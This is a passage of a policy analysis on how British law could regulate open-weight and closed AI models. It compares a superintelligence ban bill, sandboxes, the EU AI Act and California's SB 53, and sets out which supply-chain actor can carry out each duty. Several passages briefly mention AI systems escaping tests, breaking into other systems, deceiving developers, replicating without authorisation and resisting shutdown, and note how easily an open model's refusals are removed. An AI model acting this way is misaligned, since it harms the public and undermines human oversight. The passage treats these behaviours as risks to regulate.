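Parliament could refuse to let developers disclaim liability, but it would need to distinguish between those who charge for their models and those who give them away. A company that charges can raise its prices to cover the risk or insure against it, but a university that gives a model away would be accepting unlimited liability for what strangers do with it, and might reasonably stop. A fairer rule would make open developers responsible for the checks they did before release and the accuracy of what they published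 about the model, and make deployers responsible for how they used it.

The committee thought the EU AI Act could provide "a useful point of departure" for these duties. By then EU legislators had provisionally agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as Osborne Clarke reported in May 2026, and to exempt machinery from the Act's direct application. British legislators could see which requirements businesses found hardest to meet, but they would have little evidence of how the rules worked in operation.

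#### A narrow bill for the largest developers

In a 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute and its co-authors supported binding duties on well-resourced developers of highly capable models. The duties to manage risks and report on them would build on the safety commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul that year. Developers with few resources would be exempt at first. The paper proposed leaving technical details such as thresholds to regulators and expert bodies, because Parliament could not amend an Act every time the technology changed.

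This proposal handles three of the four developers well, since it covers the US laboratory but not the firm or the university. It also called for a high standard of evidence before the state restricted open release, which it described as beneficial up to then. Its evidence predates DeepSeek's R1 and the hacking abilities of 2026, so a government applying the same standard now could reach a different conclusion.

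The exemption for small developers has a weakness. If training gets cheap enough, a developer with few resources will eventually be able to build a dangerous model, and the exemption would then protect that developer. The paper itself predicted that open release might become a problem as models became more capable and training became cheaper. Small developers could be permanently exempt from routine reports, but their exemption from testing should end when one of their models passes the capability screen.

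#### A ban on superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures for national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that a week later more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to change his mind.

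The campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI as 'toolkit' developed to support AI projects* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligent AI, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. The bill would also monitor and restrict developments that could lead to such a system. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban.

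The definition depends on what a system can do, so it covers open and closed models equally. The main ban would probably not apply to any of the four developers' present models. The US laboratory could come under the controls on earlier steps if it did the relevant research in Britain, as Google DeepMind might. The Chinese laboratory would be affected only if other countries joined the ban.

The definition would be difficult to apply before anyone had built the system. A hacking model that could disable a police network for a day might "render ineffective" a human authority, but Sobel presumably has something very different in mind when he describes an entity that resists being shut down. Developers would need to know which test results would bring a system under the definition, especially if a mistake could send someone to prison. The day after Sobel presented his bill, the human rights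 committee recommended a similar prohibition at a meeting chaired by Lord Alton, but it wanted a public consultation on the list of banned practices first.

#### Sandboxes

The Regulating for Growth Bill, which Starmer's government announced in May 2026, would give regulatory sandboxes a legal basis. In a sandbox, a regulator temporarily relaxes rules so that a company can test a product with real users under supervision. Osborne Clarke reports that businesses across the economy could use sandboxes for AI and other new technologies. A government witness told a parliamentary committee that one such scheme, the AI Growth Lab, was a response to static regulation that might not suit how AI was developing.

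The twenty-person firm would gain most. It could try its tenancy assistant with a few letting agents and learn what the regulator expected before paying for full compliance. Some evidence suggests that sandboxes help small companies. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox. Investors may have valued the regulator's attention as much as the relaxed rules.

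A sandbox works because the regulator can limit the number of users and end the trial. A firm could therefore test a product built on open weights, as long as it ran the product itself. A developer could not test the release of a model's weights this way, because people outside the trial could keep the files when it ended. Sandboxes also cannot make a frontier laboratory test its model, because they relax existing duties and Britain has not yet imposed a duty to test.

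### What the EU and California chose

The EU AI Act sets four basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. An open-source developer is exempt from the documentation and information duties if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and its licence lets people use, change and share the model freely.

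The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can dispute the presumption and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyber attack, whether or not they publish the weights. Protecting weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them, but the other duties still make sense.

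Under the Act, releasing a model openly reduces the paperwork for ordinary models but does not affect whether a very capable one needs testing. The university benefits if its model is large enough for the Act to cover. Moonshot probably does not, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use from the exemption, and Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from large firms that sell access.

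The guidelines also protect the twenty-person firm. A business that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a third is about as much compute as DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch. But removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so even the most dangerous modifications can fall below the one-third limit.

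The EU's code of practice accepts that open developers can't do everything closed ones can. It encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users, according to *Beyond the Binary*. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Mistral and Pleias, a small French developer of open models, but no Chinese laboratory. Open developers can evidently accept the code, but the ones that now lead the field had not signed it. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine changes what they do.

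California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

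SB 53 has no exemption for open models and treats publishing weights as a form of deployment. It does not cover the British firm, because the firm has not itself used enough compute to reach the law's threshold. A university that trained a frontier model would have some duties, but could avoid the heaviest if its revenue was low enough. The law therefore solves the fixed-cost problem more neatly than the EU does. But this approach depends on companies assessing themselves, and on a compute threshold so high that it may miss the best Chinese models.

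SB 53 has given outsiders a legal standard to hold AI companies to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own published plan required, which OpenAI denied. Before the law, a company that ignored its own safety plan risked little more than embarrassment. The maximum penalty is still only $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

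The law has produced less evidence about incidents. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incident reports in or after January 2027. The law's definition of an incident may also keep the number of reports low, because most of its categories require injury, death or catastrophic harm. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A British reporting rule that included near misses would collect more useful warnings.

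### Who can carry out each duty?

A single law can place the same duty on developers of open and closed models if both can perform it. If only one can, lawmakers must either assign the duty to someone else in the supply chain or require more before release.

| Duty | Developer selling access | Developer publishing weights | Host or firm adapting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Can test the model and the safeguards around it | Has to test the model with its refusals removed | Can retest what it has changed |
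| Disclose risks and limits | Can inform its customers directly | Can publish them with the weights | Can pass them on and name the original model |
| Report incidents | Learns of them from its own records | Depends on reports from hosts and users | Can report what it sees |
| Monitor use | Can do so | Cannot do so for other people's copies | A host can do so |
| Withdraw the model | Can do so for everyone | Can only stop distributing it | Can switch off its own copy |
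| Release in stages | Can widen or narrow access later | Has to finish before publishing | Can delay offering it |

#### Duties for both

Testing before release can use the same list of dangers for both laboratories. The US laboratory, whose model is closed, might be able to show that its interface blocks dangerous requests. The Chinese laboratory, whose model is open, would have to show that its model was acceptable even after someone had removed its refusals. The open developer's burden is heavier because of what users will be able to do with its model, not because of a separate rule against openness. Closed developers should run the harder test as well, in case somebody steals the weights.

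A disclosure rule also suits both open and closed models, though outsiders need different information about each. Researchers can test an open model's published weights themselves but may know nothing about its training data. With a closed model, they often have to trust the developer's account. Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reason to hide details that would help attackers, but a disclosure rule is weak if the company alone decides what to hide. The regulator could see the full text and approve any cuts.

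Burnham answered an earlier question with principles that included independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedding experts could work well in a large laboratory, where they could also watch how staff used unreleased models. It would make no sense in a firm of twenty people, and in most other cases a foreign government would have to tolerate it. A law should therefore require independent verification without specifying the method.

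Incident reporting is the hardest of the shared duties to define. In its questions for the four companies, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee mentioned deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing. A successful attempt to get round a closed model's safeguards is useful to know about, but with an open model this may happen within hours of publication and on thousands of private machines. If every case counted as an incident, an open developer could never comply. A better rule would define incidents as harm, near misses and newly discovered dangers, and would require whoever finds out first to report them.

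#### Duties for only one

Whoever runs a model can monitor and withdraw it. The US laboratory can do this when it sells access to its own model, and a cloud company can do it when it hosts the Chinese model for British customers. Parliament could cover both with one rule that bars anyone from selling access in Britain to a model above the capability threshold until an approved body has tested it. The rule would apply equally to open and closed models, and to British and foreign ones.

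A single set of rules would still need to deal with fixed costs. If seven hosts offer the same unmodified model, seven assessments would waste money and drive out the smallest hosts, so one assessment should cover them all. A public body could pay for it when the developer refused, as AISI has in effect done by testing leading Chinese models after release. If 200 British firms built on one of these models and AISI spent £500,000 assessing it, the cost would be £2,500 per firm. If every firm commissioned its own assessment at the same price, the total would be £100 million.

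This rule would not cover organisations that download the weights and run them privately. That is sensible for most hospitals and universities, because they are not supplying the model to strangers, but it would also exempt criminals who run the model privately. Reynolds's worry about losing access would apply to any foreign laboratory that refused the test. Ministers could reduce the delay by accepting the results of trusted foreign tests.

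Staged release matters most for weights, because publishing them is permanent. For closed models, a staged-release rule would mostly formalise what companies already do.

#### A rule for copies already in circulation

Parliament has already regulated some models regardless of how their developers released them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating images of child sexual abuse. Osborne Clarke says this includes AI models optimised for this purpose, and that companies as well as individuals can commit the offence. A separate offence covers making, adapting or supplying tools, including online services, for creating fake intimate images of people.

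These offences depend on the purpose of the modified model. Someone who fine-tunes a general image model for abuse commits the first offence, and so does someone who knowingly keeps the result on a private computer, where no developer or host can see it. The laboratory that published the original model does not commit that offence merely because somebody could misuse the model. Similarly, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to adapt a program intending that someone will use it for a hacking attack.

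The Commons committee lists criminalising misuse among its five approaches. The main limitations of this approach are that the police need to find the offender and that general-purpose models may be dangerous enough without any adaptation. An attacker who downloads a capable model and gives it ordinary instructions does not possess a specially made tool. Protection against that attacker depends on the offence of hacking itself and on whatever testing took place before the weights became public.
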